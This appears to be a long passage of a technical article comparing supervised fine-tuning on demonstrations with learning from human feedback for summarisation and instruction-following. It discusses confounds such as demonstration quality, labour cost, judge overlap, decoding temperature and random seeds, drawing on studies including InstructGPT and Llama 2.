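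But similar averages can hide different faults. On XSum, BERTS2S misrepresented information from the article in 16.9% of its summaries, compared with 7.4% for the journalists. The Reddit models may likewise have made mistakes of their own while avoiding some of the writers'. If so, better references would have removed only the faults the models had learned from the writers, and the models would have improved less than the references.

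### Whether better references make better models

Paraskevopoulou and colleagues tested this directly, keeping the training method fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on sets of abstracts drawn from a pool of 100,000. Some sets contained the abstracts with the highest AlignScores, and others were random samples of the same size. They then scored the models' summaries of 500 other papers with AlignScore, G-Eval and two other automatic measures. SummaC tests whether the source implies each statement, and FineSurE checks each sentence for factual errors.

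| Training set | AlignScore | SummaC | G-Eval | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random abstracts | 0.825 | 0.392 | 0.843 | 0.913 |
| 5,000 best-supported abstracts | 0.883 | 0.398 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
| All 100,000 abstracts | 0.828 | 0.391 | 0.874 | 0.935 |

Training on the selected 5,000 examples gave better results than training on a random 5,000 on every measure, and better results than training on the full pool on all but G-Eval. The rise in AlignScore is partly circular, because AlignScore was also used to select the training data. FineSurE was not used in the selection, and its score rose from 0.913 to 0.957. If that score is the share of sentences without an error, the error rate fell by about half.

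This is a real data effect, but it does not transfer easily to the Reddit experiment. No people judged the summaries, and abstracts were selected only for whether the source supports them. Selecting on that basis can make other results worse. With only 1,000 abstracts, the selected set scored lower on G-Eval than the random one, 0.824 against 0.838. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues also warn that selection may reduce the diversity of the training data. The four measures agreed only weakly about which abstracts were good, so references that are better by one measure may not be better by another.

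Their result shows that a small, well-chosen set can substitute for a much larger one. An equal-labour baseline could therefore have performed well despite having few demonstrations.

### Faults that better writing might not cure

Stiennon and colleagues attributed only part of imitation's problems to low-quality demonstrations. They also pointed out that the supervised loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. This would not matter for a perfect imitator that made neither kind of error, but a real model has limited capacity and will waste some of it predicting synonyms.

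The reward model, by contrast, was sensitive to meaning. It scored a reference summary above a version with the participants' roles reversed about 97% of the time. The supervised models' probabilities were a much worse guide to quality. For pairs of summaries from the larger feedback model, labellers preferred the one with the higher reward model score 62% of the time, but preferred the one the supervised models made more probable no more than half the time. Larger supervised models were not reliably better. But those probabilities measure resemblance to Reddit users' writing, so the data may again partly explain the low agreement.

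Li and colleagues provide evidence that the problem can persist with better examples. They fine-tuned a model only on the preferred replies from a public set of human comparisons between chatbot replies. On new pairs, the model still assigned a higher probability to the rejected reply than to the preferred one. Length may explain some of this, since every additional token lowers the probability of the whole text. In the 2020 experiment, the supervised models assigned the higher probability to the shorter of two supervised summaries more than 70% of the time.

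As a remedy, they propose learning a reward from the demonstrations by training a score that is higher for the human text than for the model's own attempts. In their smallest example, a model starts with equal probabilities for three replies and sees one demonstration. SFT moves all the probability to the demonstrated reply. Their method raises its probability to only 58% if the largest possible reward and $\beta$ are both 1. This reduces the harm from a single bad demonstration but also the benefit from a good one, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two. On a public leaderboard, the method raised the average score from 59.47% to 61.03%. Part of the apparent limit from demonstration quality therefore comes from SFT, although that part was small in this test.

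Errors can also compound. During SFT the model continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it had a 1% chance of a bad token at each step, 38% of 48-token summaries would contain at least one, and 99% of 500-token texts would. After a mistake, the model is continuing text unlike what it was trained on, so another mistake becomes more likely. Even perfect demonstrations don't expose the model to its own mistakes, as reinforcement learning does. Stiennon and colleagues expected this to matter most for long outputs, so compounding errors are a weaker explanation for their results on short summaries.

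People may also be able to recognise a better summary than they can write. *Beyond Transcripts* (2026) offers some support for this from summaries of recorded speech. People who worked from the audio wrote shorter and less informative summaries than people who had a transcript, and their summaries became as informative as those of language models only after several rounds of editing by colleagues. The first drafts were therefore worse than what the same kind of annotator could produce by editing existing text.

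When OpenAI's labellers edited Reddit references and the supervised models' summaries, other people preferred the edited version about 84% of the time. The labellers could therefore write better summaries than those in the training data, at least when they had a draft to work from. The edits do not show how well the labellers would have written summaries from scratch, which is harder.

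## How a controlled comparison separates the data from the training method

The claim that adding feedback to existing data improved a model is narrower than the claim that learning from feedback is better than learning from demonstrations. To test the narrower claim, researchers can train a model on whatever demonstrations they have, continue training with feedback, and measure the change. They do not need better demonstrations as a control, because the claim is only about what feedback added to the existing ones. The broader claim compares two uses of careful human work, giving feedback and producing demonstrations, so testing it also requires a model trained on carefully produced demonstrations.

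The 2020 feedback models started as supervised models and then overtook them, which shows that adding feedback helped. It doesn't show whether feedback was a better use of the labellers' work than writing careful summaries for supervised training. The supervised model beat the Reddit references 43% of the time, and the feedback model 61%. Those results are compatible with a supervised model trained on careful summaries winning 50% of the time, or 70%. Feedback would have been the better use of the labellers' work if that figure were 50%, but not if it were 70%.

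### Four models instead of two

A two-by-two design has one model for each combination of demonstration quality (ordinary or good) and training method (with or without feedback). In the example below, the top row contains the two win rates from 2020, treated as if they came from models of the same size. The numbers in the bottom row are invented.

| | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then feedback |
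|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | $W_O$ = 43% | $W_{OF}$ = 61% |
| Good demonstrations | $W_G$ = 58% | $W_{GF}$ = 66% |

The data effect is the change from replacing the demonstrations with better ones while the training method stays the same:

$$W_G - W_O = 15 \text{ points without feedback}, \qquad W_{GF} - W_{OF} = 5 \text{ points with it}$$

The method effect is the change from replacing the training method while the quality or the cost of the data stays the same. With the quality of the demonstrations fixed, it is

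$$W_{OF} - W_O = 18 \text{ points (ordinary)}, \qquad W_{GF} - W_G = 8 \text{ points (good)}$$

If the good summaries took as much labour to write as the comparisons took to make, the gap with labour held fixed is $W_{OF} - W_G$, or 3 points.

| Comparison | Gap | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 61 against 43 | 18 points | Does feedback improve a model trained on the demonstrations we have? |
| 66 against 58 | 8 points | Is feedback still worth adding when the demonstrations are good? |
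| 61 against 58 | 3 points | Should people spend their time judging summaries or writing them? |

The interaction measures how far one effect depends on the other:

$$(W_{GF} - W_G) - (W_{OF} - W_O) = 8 - 18 = -10 \text{ points}$$

One would expect a negative interaction if good demonstrations and feedback correct some of the same faults, such as leaving out the main point of a post. If the effects added up, the first three win rates would imply 76% for the fourth model, not 66%.

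The interaction also means that the data have no single share of the 23-point improvement. If the good demonstrations come first, they contribute 15 points and feedback contributes 8. If feedback comes first, it contributes 18 points and the demonstrations contribute 5. Anyone who says that "most of the gain was data" therefore has to specify which comparison they mean.

Some interactions appear only because of the scale used. If the four win rates were 50%, 73%, 73% and 88%, the interaction would be −8 percentage points. In log-odds it would be zero, because each improvement would add 1.0 with or without the other. The invented example has an interaction on both scales. In log-odds, feedback adds 0.73 to the model trained on ordinary demonstrations and only 0.34 to the model trained on good ones.

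*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested all four combinations of two training methods and two sets of training puzzles. It used a different task, training a small language model to solve counting puzzles whose answers a program can check. The supervised method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples solutions from the model and trains it to imitate the correct ones. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several solutions to each puzzle and rewards the model according to how each compares with the others. Both methods had 19,200 sampled solutions to the same 100 puzzles, which were either all easy or of mixed difficulty.

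| | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | 65.9% correct | 74.3% correct |
| Mixed puzzles | 69.6% correct | 78.8% correct |

The method effect is 8.4 points on the easy puzzles and 9.2 on the mixed ones, and the data effect is about 4 points with either method. The 0.8-point interaction is smaller than the changes of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry saw when re-evaluating the same model on another machine. Comparing a supervised model trained on easy puzzles with a GRPO model trained on mixed ones would have shown a gap of 12.9 points, about 4 of them due to the puzzles and the rest to the method. However, the experiment varied the difficulty of the puzzles, not the quality of demonstrations, and Chaudhry added these two comparisons of the methods after seeing the test results.

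### What counts as equal data

To equalize the resources that go into each arm's data, experimenters have to choose a unit. They could give both arms the same number of items, the same hours of human work or the same amount of money, and the choice can change which arm performs better.

Suppose two teams start from the same Reddit-trained summariser. One collects 10,000 comparisons and reaches a win rate of 60%. The other collects careful summaries and would reach 62% with 10,000 of them, with each doubling or halving of that number raising or lowering the win rate by 5 points. These learning curves are invented, but there are estimates of the time and money each kind of data takes. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that labellers took about 6.5 minutes to read and summarise a passage and 1.8 minutes per comparison, since they usually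 made three comparisons for each passage they read. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites prices of $0.67 for a human comparison and $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration.

| What the teams share | Comparisons | Careful summaries | Feedback wins | Imitation wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 10,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 62% |
| 300 hours | 10,000 | 2,800 | 60% | 53% |
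| $6,700, at $1.00 per summary | 10,000 | 6,700 | 60% | 59% |
| $6,700, at $0.50 per summary | 10,000 | 13,400 | 60% | 64% |

Imitation is ahead when the teams collect equal numbers of items, and feedback is well ahead when they spend equal hours. When they spend equal money, the better method depends on the price of a summary. The times and prices come from different tasks, so no real project would have exactly this budget, but even modest differences in time or price can reverse the ranking.

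Counting items treats a judgment that conveys at most one bit of information as equal to a whole written text. Counting money gives a practical answer for one buyer, but prices change, and Reddit summaries would count as free. When AI models supply the data, it is uncertain whether a comparison or a demonstration costs more. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that a comparison may cost more because the model has to read both candidates. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about half as much for a comparison as for a demonstration in their project on school mathematics. Hours are the best unit for deciding how a given group of labellers should spend its time, as long as they include reading, training and checking.

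Having the same people produce the demonstrations and the comparisons controls for differences between annotators, which matching budgets cannot do. Raghavendra and colleagues required both kinds of data to be human or both to be synthetic, so that quality would not differ too much. For summarisation, however, they paired summaries by Reddit users with comparisons by OpenAI's labellers, so demonstration quality remains a confound, as it was in 2020. They trained on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly without a separate reward model. Training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations.

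On its own, the summarisation result could reflect the poor quality of the Reddit summaries. But Raghavendra and colleagues found the same pattern for helpfulness and school mathematics, where the demonstrations and comparisons had more similar origins, so demonstration quality is unlikely to explain all of it. They also found that demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, and that a larger share of comparisons worked better at larger budgets. An experiment at one budget could therefore miss a reversal in the ranking at another.

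Training both models on the same prompts (the inputs they answer) removes differences in subject matter, but one model may still learn from more answers per prompt than the other. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems and tested whether the training also improved its reasoning in other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those subjects from 33.8 to 43.8. But the model trained with reinforcement learning had sampled eight solutions per problem, while the supervised model had seen a single correct solution.

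| What the supervised data match | Size of the supervised dataset | Result on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | About 15,000 solutions | Clearly worse than reinforcement learning |
| Problems solved during reinforcement learning | About 10,000 | Better than matching all problems |
| Correct solutions | About 39,000 | Slightly worse than reinforcement learning |
| All solutions, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | About equal to reinforcement learning |

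Training the supervised model on a mix of solutions from two sources then put it ahead. This shows how much a verdict can depend on the unit, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could have skipped reinforcement learning, because 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained that way.

The source of the solutions may also help explain why Chaudhry reached the opposite conclusion. In that experiment, the supervised solutions came from a model that had received no further training, so its correct answers were probably less useful as demonstrations. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise attributes many reported weaknesses of supervised training to restricted data rather than to its loss.

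Researchers can give both methods the same data by turning demonstrations into a reward. *RLSR* (2025) does this with embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. On two datasets, training an 8-billion-parameter model against this reward beat SFT on 12 and 16 of 18 benchmarks. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it won on 13 and 9, which rose to 15 and 12 when a stronger model supplied the embeddings. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can have an advantage without any human comparisons. But the embedding model adds information beyond the demonstrations, and the design does not test whether people should write demonstrations or judge outputs.

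### Judges who supplied no training data

Even with matched training data, the evaluation can favour one arm. Suppose judge $j$ gives summary $y$ of post $x$ the score

$$r_j(x, y) = s(x, y) + t_j(x, y)$$

where $s$ is the standard that all judges share and $t_j$ is the judge's own taste. Feedback training raises both the shared part and the average taste of the people who supplied the comparisons. If those people also judge the finished model, its win rate includes its fit to their tastes. For example, if tastes accounted for 0.10 of a lead of 0.45 log-odds, new judges would lower the win rate from 61% to 59%.

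This overlap favours feedback when the judges supplied only comparisons, as in 2020, and imitation when they wrote the demonstrations. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found such an effect among AI models, with judges biased towards "student" models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The bias was larger for smaller students and harder to detect on subjective questions, which is a concern for summarisation. The effect may well differ in size among people.

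Recruiting new judges removes the influence of the original judges' individual tastes, but not necessarily that of the standard the researchers taught. If the new judges receive the same instructions, their judgments can show which method best meets that standard. To learn whether people outside the project prefer the same summaries, researchers need a separate group of ordinary readers who haven't received the instructions.

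### Length, temperature and tuning

When judges prefer longer summaries, a comparison that doesn't control for length favours the model that writes more. In Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 study, that was the model trained on feedback, and they adjusted for length by regression. Wu and colleagues instead asked labellers how well each summary used its length, and found that length then had little effect on the ratings.

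Long answers can also lower reinforcement learning's score. Chaudhry scored any answer that reached a length limit as wrong, and on the harder test puzzles the limit cut off 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' answers. Chaudhry drew no conclusions from those puzzles. On the main test, GRPO stayed 6.0 to 7.8 points ahead even when every cut-off supervised answer counted as correct and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong.

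The decoding temperature, $T$, controls how random a model's choice of words is. If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, it samples from

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $u$. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay as they are, and as $T$ approaches zero the model always takes the most probable token. If a good word has a probability of 70% and a bad one 30%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 84% and 16%.

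Feedback training already tends to concentrate probability on preferred outputs, so using the same high temperature for both models usually hurts the supervised model more. But a temperature of zero is not always best for the supervised model. Wu and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter supervised model did best at about 0.6 and their 175-billion-parameter one at about 0.3. Researchers should therefore choose the temperature separately for each model, using posts that are not in the final test.

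Unequal tuning usually favours the method researchers are developing, because they spend more time on it. Chaudhry reversed this bias by trying nine combinations of settings for each of the three supervised arms (27 runs in all) while using one published recipe for GRPO. But tuning cannot fix every weakness in a baseline. Supervised training still barely changed the model's accuracy on the main test, perhaps because only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions to the mixed puzzles were for hard ones.

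The same setting can suit one method and not another, so methods compared under identical settings may not be equally well tuned. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods in one software framework with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule. On school mathematics, SFT was 5.3 points ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 7.4 points behind at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the shared settings could also explain part of it, since Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that DPO's best learning rate changes with model size.

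Mahadik and colleagues also found that DPO settings that worked well on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that the settings with the lowest validation loss were often not the best on the final benchmarks. If the same is true of SFT, settings tuned on Reddit summaries would put a model trained on better summaries at a disadvantage. Each arm therefore needs its own search, with settings chosen by human preferences.

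### Several random seeds

A random seed determines chance features of a training run, such as the order of the examples. With only one seed, researchers can mistake a chance difference for an effect of the training method, though this error does not consistently favour either method. Reporting only the best runs favours whichever method the researchers ran more often. Li discovered that a software bug had made supposedly different seeds produce identical supervised runs, which hid the variation between seeds. After the bug was fixed, the standard deviation between DPO runs was 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 points at 3 billion.

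This matters most for small gaps. With three seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 2.0, the difference between two arms has a standard error of 1.6 points. The 18-point gap in the invented example would be clear, but the 3-point gap would be less than twice its standard error. An interaction is harder to measure because it combines the errors of four arms instead of two. Measuring it as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many runs in each arm, or four times as many in total.

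### The ideal summarisation experiment

An ideal version of the Reddit experiment would start with one group of labellers, trained together, and assign them at random to write summaries or to compare them. Using the invented times of ten minutes for a careful summary and three for a comparison, 3,200 hours would produce about 19,000 summaries or 64,000 comparisons. The experiment needs five arms, all with models of the same size:

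| Arm | Demonstrations | Feedback | Labeller hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reddit | None | 0 |
| Written | Labellers | None | 3,200 |
| Judged | Reddit | Comparisons | 3,200 |
| Written and judged | Labellers | Comparisons | 6,400 |
| Split | Labellers | Comparisons | 1,600 writing and 1,600 judging |

The first four arms form the two-by-two. We include the split arm because the "written and judged" arm takes twice as many hours as its neighbours, and dividing 3,200 hours between writing and judging might work better than spending them all on either one. Each feedback arm needs comparisons of its own model's summaries, since a reward model trained only on weak summaries may not be able to rank strong ones.

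The rest of the specification follows from the controls:

| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Posts | One pool for every arm, with separate posts for tuning and for the final test |
| Instructions | The same standard and length range for writers, labellers making comparisons, and judges |
| Judges | New people who do not know which model wrote a summary, plus a group of untrained readers |
| Contests | Arms directly against each other, and each against careful summaries that no model trained on |
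| Length | The same limit for all models, with results before and after adjustment |
| Temperature and settings | The same number of trial runs per arm, selected by human preference on the tuning posts |
| Repetition | Five seeds per arm and about 5,000 final judgments per arm |
| Budgets | A smaller and a larger budget than 3,200 hours, to see whether the curves cross |
| Predictions | Published before training, with the results that would refute them |

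In the main feedback arms, reinforcement learning should use only posts for which the labellers wrote or compared summaries. A further run could use all available posts to measure the benefit of learning from posts without summaries. The trial runs for the supervised arms should include training on the Reddit summaries and then on the labellers' summaries, because discarding the larger dataset might put those arms at a disadvantage.

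If the split arm reused half of the written summaries, testing the 3,200-hour budget would take 11,200 hours of labelling, about three and a half times as long as the comparisons alone. The final judgments and the other budgets would add to this. A pilot at a tenth of the size would take about 1,100 hours. It would be too small to detect a 3-point gap, but it could distinguish a supervised model that reaches 50% from one that reaches 70%.

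## When the same people write the demonstrations and make the judgments

A year after the Reddit paper, OpenAI ran an experiment much closer to the missing baseline. Wu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, were training GPT-3 models to summarise novels, and they compared imitation with feedback on passages from the books. They note that the Reddit references were often poor summaries, which left open whether feedback would beat an equal number of high-quality demonstrations. To test this, they had the same trained labellers write the demonstrations and compare summaries.

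### Writing and judging book passages

A novel is too long for these models to read at once, so Wu and colleagues cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. A model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until one summary covers the whole book. The comparison of training methods used only the passage summaries, and only those for the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, which saved labellers' time.

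The same guidelines applied to writing and judging summaries. By these guidelines, a good summary includes what is important and leaves out what is not, agrees with the passage, and makes sense to someone who has not read it. OpenAI paid the labellers by the hour, often had a second labeller comment on the first one's work, and employed many people who had worked on the Reddit project. The writers therefore knew the standard that the judges would apply, unlike the Reddit users.

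The researchers trained three supervised models, each with 6 billion parameters, on a quarter, half and all of about 20,000 demonstrations. They then trained the quarter and half models further with feedback. Labellers compared pairs of each model's own summaries, making about one comparison for each demonstration used to train that model. The researchers fitted a reward model to those comparisons and ran a single round of reinforcement learning.

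With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the feedback model performed about as well as the supervised model with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly outperformed the supervised model with 20,000 demonstrations. Adding comparisons therefore helped about as much as adding the same number of demonstrations to the first 5,000, and helped more after the first 10,000, because additional demonstrations were helping less and less.

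This is surprising given how little information the comparisons conveyed. A ranking of three summaries has six possible outcomes, so it conveys at most $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. If all 5,000 comparisons came in sets of three, they conveyed at most 4,300 bits in total, while Wu and colleagues estimate that a single demonstration could convey thousands. A likely explanation is that much of the information in a demonstration concerns wording that doesn't affect quality, whereas a comparison concerns only the quality of the kind of summary the model currently writes.

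### The hours behind each model

The comparisons were also quicker to make. The 6.5 minutes for a demonstration consist of 2.5 minutes of reading and 4 of writing. Choosing between two summaries took 1.5 minutes, so a single comparison would take 4 with the reading included, which is a modest saving. The saving grows when labellers make three comparisons for each passage they read:

$$\frac{2.5}{3} + 1.5 \approx 2.3 \text{ minutes per comparison}$$

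In practice they took 1.8 minutes, perhaps because the three comparisons usually involved the same three summaries, so the labeller had fewer texts to read. The researchers also tried to save reading time on demonstrations by asking for several summaries of one passage, but these were too similar to be worth collecting.

If 1,000 comparisons count as one unit of labour, 1,000 demonstrations count as roughly three units. The table gives the totals in these units and in hours, using the measured times of 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

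| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Units of labour | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, from the quarter model | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 690 |
| Supervised, half of the data | 10,000 | 0 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Feedback, from the half model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 1,380 |
| Supervised, all of the data | 20,000 | 0 | 60 | 2,170 |

The smaller feedback run matched its supervised rival with about two thirds of the labour, and the larger one beat its rival with the same saving. None of these pairs has equal labour, but the result at equal labour follows if more demonstrations never make a supervised model worse. Let $B(d)$ be the quality of a supervised model trained on $d$ thousand demonstrations, and $F(d, c)$ the quality after adding $c$ thousand comparisons. The hours behind the two feedback models would have paid for about 6,400 and 12,800 demonstrations, so

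$$F(5, 5) \approx B(10) \ge B(6.4), \qquad F(10, 10) > B(20) \ge B(12.8)$$

Feedback therefore does at least as well at the smaller budget and better at the larger one. Wu and colleagues also plotted their results against estimated labelling time, and feedback had a larger advantage by that measure than by number of items.

This conclusion does not depend on the shared reading time. If every comparison had needed a fresh passage and taken 4 minutes, the feedback models would have required 875 and 1,750 hours of labour, still less than the corresponding supervised models. At the smaller budget, the two methods would have required equal labour only if a comparison took as long as a demonstration.

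### The value of the next hour

Both feedback models had already learned from thousands of demonstrations, so the experiment measures the value of an additional hour of labour once some demonstrations exist, rather than comparing feedback with demonstrations from scratch. A team that already has 10,000 demonstrations would gain more from collecting 10,000 comparisons than from collecting more demonstrations, because the supervised model still performed worse after training on 10,000 more demonstrations, which took over three times as much labour as the comparisons.

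Wu and colleagues limit their claim to models that have "passed a quality threshold", so a team with no demonstrations cannot use this result to decide how to begin. The threshold probably varies with the model and the task, since Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter found a similar one at only about 1,000 examples.

The passages experiment fills in the good-demonstrations row of the two-by-two design. Feedback improved models that had learned from careful writing, so poor demonstrations cannot be the whole reason feedback helps. No model learned from scraped summaries of the same passages, so the ordinary-demonstrations row is missing and the experiment measures a method effect but no data effect.

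### Limits of the passages experiment

Wu and colleagues tested one task and one model size, at two budgets. They used the opening passages of novels, and feedback's advantage could be larger or smaller on Reddit posts. It might be larger because reward modelling had worked less well on the passages than on the posts, which is why the researchers later regretted not using shorter passages. But short posts are also easier to summarise well, and better demonstrations would help the supervised model.

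The error bars come from resampling the labellers' ratings, so they show how uncertain the ratings are but not how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the models. Variation between training runs is unlikely to overturn the clear win at the larger budget, but it could have hidden a real difference at the smaller one, where the result was nearly a tie.

The supervised models generated their summaries at a temperature of 0.6, which was the best setting for a supervised model of this size, and the feedback models generated theirs at zero. The published temperature tests cover only supervised models, so any benefit from tuning the temperature went to those models.

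A more serious limitation is that the judges came from the pool of labellers who had supplied the training data, as in 2020. The overlap is fairer this time because the same pool also wrote the demonstrations, but it isn't perfectly even. Rating a summary is more like comparing two summaries than writing one, and labellers in this project rated summaries from 1 to 7 during the same task in which they compared them. If people notice different things as readers than as writers, a model trained on their comparisons will fit their ratings better than one trained on their demonstrations. Ratings from people outside the pool would have shown how much this mattered.

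Counting hours of labour also leaves out computation. Training on feedback requires a reward model and a reinforcement learning run, and both take time to set up and tune.

### Summaries of whole books

The paper's best-known results concern whole books and do not come from this controlled comparison. Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and had two labellers read each one and rate summaries of it by models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The feedback models significantly outperformed the supervised one at the larger size, but improved on it less at the smaller size.

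But the feedback models had learned from much more human data, as the researchers point out, so the whole-book results mix the effects of the method and the amount of data. The results do show that in 2021 models trained with either method did much worse on average than people who had read the book. The best model received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries.

Whole books also come closer to the situation for which OpenAI had recommended reward modelling, in which good demonstrations are very expensive. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, in total over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. Breaking the book into passages avoided most of this time for both demonstrations and judgments, so the project never compared the two when each took that long.

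### InstructGPT

OpenAI next applied the procedure to many kinds of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 trained to do what a user asks. Summarisation made up only about 4% of the requests. A team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the models' outputs and judged the results. They were selected for skill in writing as well as in judging. Candidates had to write answers to a set of sensitive requests, and the researchers looked for an average grade of about 6 out of 7.

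Contractors preferred the feedback model with 175 billion parameters to the supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time, a lead of 1.0 log-odds. Both models had learned from demonstrations written by the same contractors, so careless demonstrations by outside writers cannot explain the lead. The most quoted finding is that contractors preferred a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, but this is little evidence about the confound because the original GPT-3 had learned from neither demonstrations nor comparisons.

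The two models still had very different data, both in amount and in kind.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by contractors | 11,295 | 6,623 |
| Prompts submitted by customers | 1,430 | 26,584 |
| Total prompts | 12,725 | 33,207 |
| Work on each prompt | One written answer | Ranking of four to nine answers |

A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs to learn from, and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the reward model was trained on many times more comparisons than there were demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how long the demonstrations or the rankings took, so the labour can't be estimated.

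The source of the prompts may matter as much. The main test used requests from customers, who had submitted 80% of the prompts for the rankings but only 11% of those for the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,144 customer prompts. The feedback model had therefore been trained on far more requests like those in the test. The team had also turned some contractor-written instructions into several training examples each by recombining their sample answers, so the demonstrations were less varied than one would expect from their number. A supervised model trained on 12,725 answers to customers' requests would have been a stronger baseline, even if the same people had written the answers.

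The researchers trained the supervised model for 16 passes through the data and selected the version that the reward model scored highest, because these scores predicted human preferences better than the supervised loss did. The supervised baseline therefore benefited indirectly from the contractors' rankings.

In the study, fine-tuning the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, and training the feedback model of the same size took 60. Both were small for OpenAI, which had used 3,640 to pretrain GPT-3, but the twelvefold difference matters to a team that starts from somebody else's pretrained model.

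### A rough data effect in the same study

Ouyang and colleagues also trained two supervised models of the same size on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, large collections of public language datasets rewritten as instructions. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons with the model trained on the contractors' roughly 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model won only 26.8%. If ties count as half a win, using the contractors' demonstrations instead of the public datasets raised the log-odds of winning by 0.9 to 1.0, with the training method unchanged. Adding feedback raised the log-odds by another 1.0.

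By these numbers, better demonstrations improved the model about as much as feedback did. The estimate is rough because FLAN and T0 differ from the contractors' data in the tasks they cover as well as in the quality of the answers. Many public datasets consist of classification and short questions, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Even correct one-word labels prepare a model poorly for writing a story.

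The log-odds also do not add up. Combined, the two gains predict that the feedback model would beat the FLAN model in 87% of direct comparisons and the T0 model in 88%, but it won 78% and 79%. Assuming a single scale therefore overstates at least one of the gains. The study cannot show that the gains were exactly equal, but it does show that changing the demonstrations can shift a supervised baseline by an amount comparable to the whole advantage of feedback.

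### Labellers who had supplied no training data

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers to check whether the models had merely learned the tastes of the contractors who trained them. The new group had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The researchers also measured preferences against the large supervised model, and describe the two groups' preferences as similar.

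In a second test, the researchers divided the original contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so about an eighth of the models' advantage over guessing came from learning the tastes of particular people.

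These results make it unlikely that the feedback model led mainly because it fit the preferences of individual judges. They are weaker evidence about readers in general, because the new labellers came from the same suppliers and worked for the same company, and the contractors in the second test had all passed the same screening. The new labellers also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original contractors, so their opinions do not seem to have varied widely.

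### Llama 2 and the limits of annotators' writing

A similar observation led a team at Meta to stop collecting demonstrations while developing a family of openly released models and the chatbots built from them (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The team first replaced millions of public training examples with a smaller number written by paid annotators, and found that the chatbot improved notably. Annotations from different suppliers also led to markedly different models. Both findings suggest that the data had a large effect, although the report gives no figures for either.

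After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, the team manually compared annotators' answers with the supervised model's on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were "often competitive". They moved most of the remaining annotation effort to preference comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091, or about 51 for every demonstration.

Touvron and colleagues write that many of them initially preferred demonstrations, which contain more information per example, but that reinforcement learning turned out to be very effective for its cost in money and time. They say this is because a supervised model learns from its annotators' worst answers as well as their best, and because people can judge answers they could not have written.

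Their measurements give some support to the first explanation. The reward model for helpfulness picked the annotators' preferred answer 80.7% of the time when they had marked it as significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. A reward model like this is best at recognising answers that are clearly worse, which is the ability needed to remove poor answers through training.

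The team also thinks that people are more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them. This is plausible, but the report doesn't measure how consistent the writing was. In a separate evaluation of helpfulness, three annotators rated each pair of answers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The claim that annotators' writing sets the limit is harder to assess. If a supervised model already writes about as well as its annotators, more demonstrations of the same quality will probably add little, but better ones might still help. So the 180 examples support the decision to stop buying that kind of demonstration, but they do not show that comparisons were the best alternative. To test that, Meta could have spent part of the comparison budget on its best writers, given them more time per answer, and trained another supervised model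 on the results.

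## When AI systems supply both the demonstrations and the judgments

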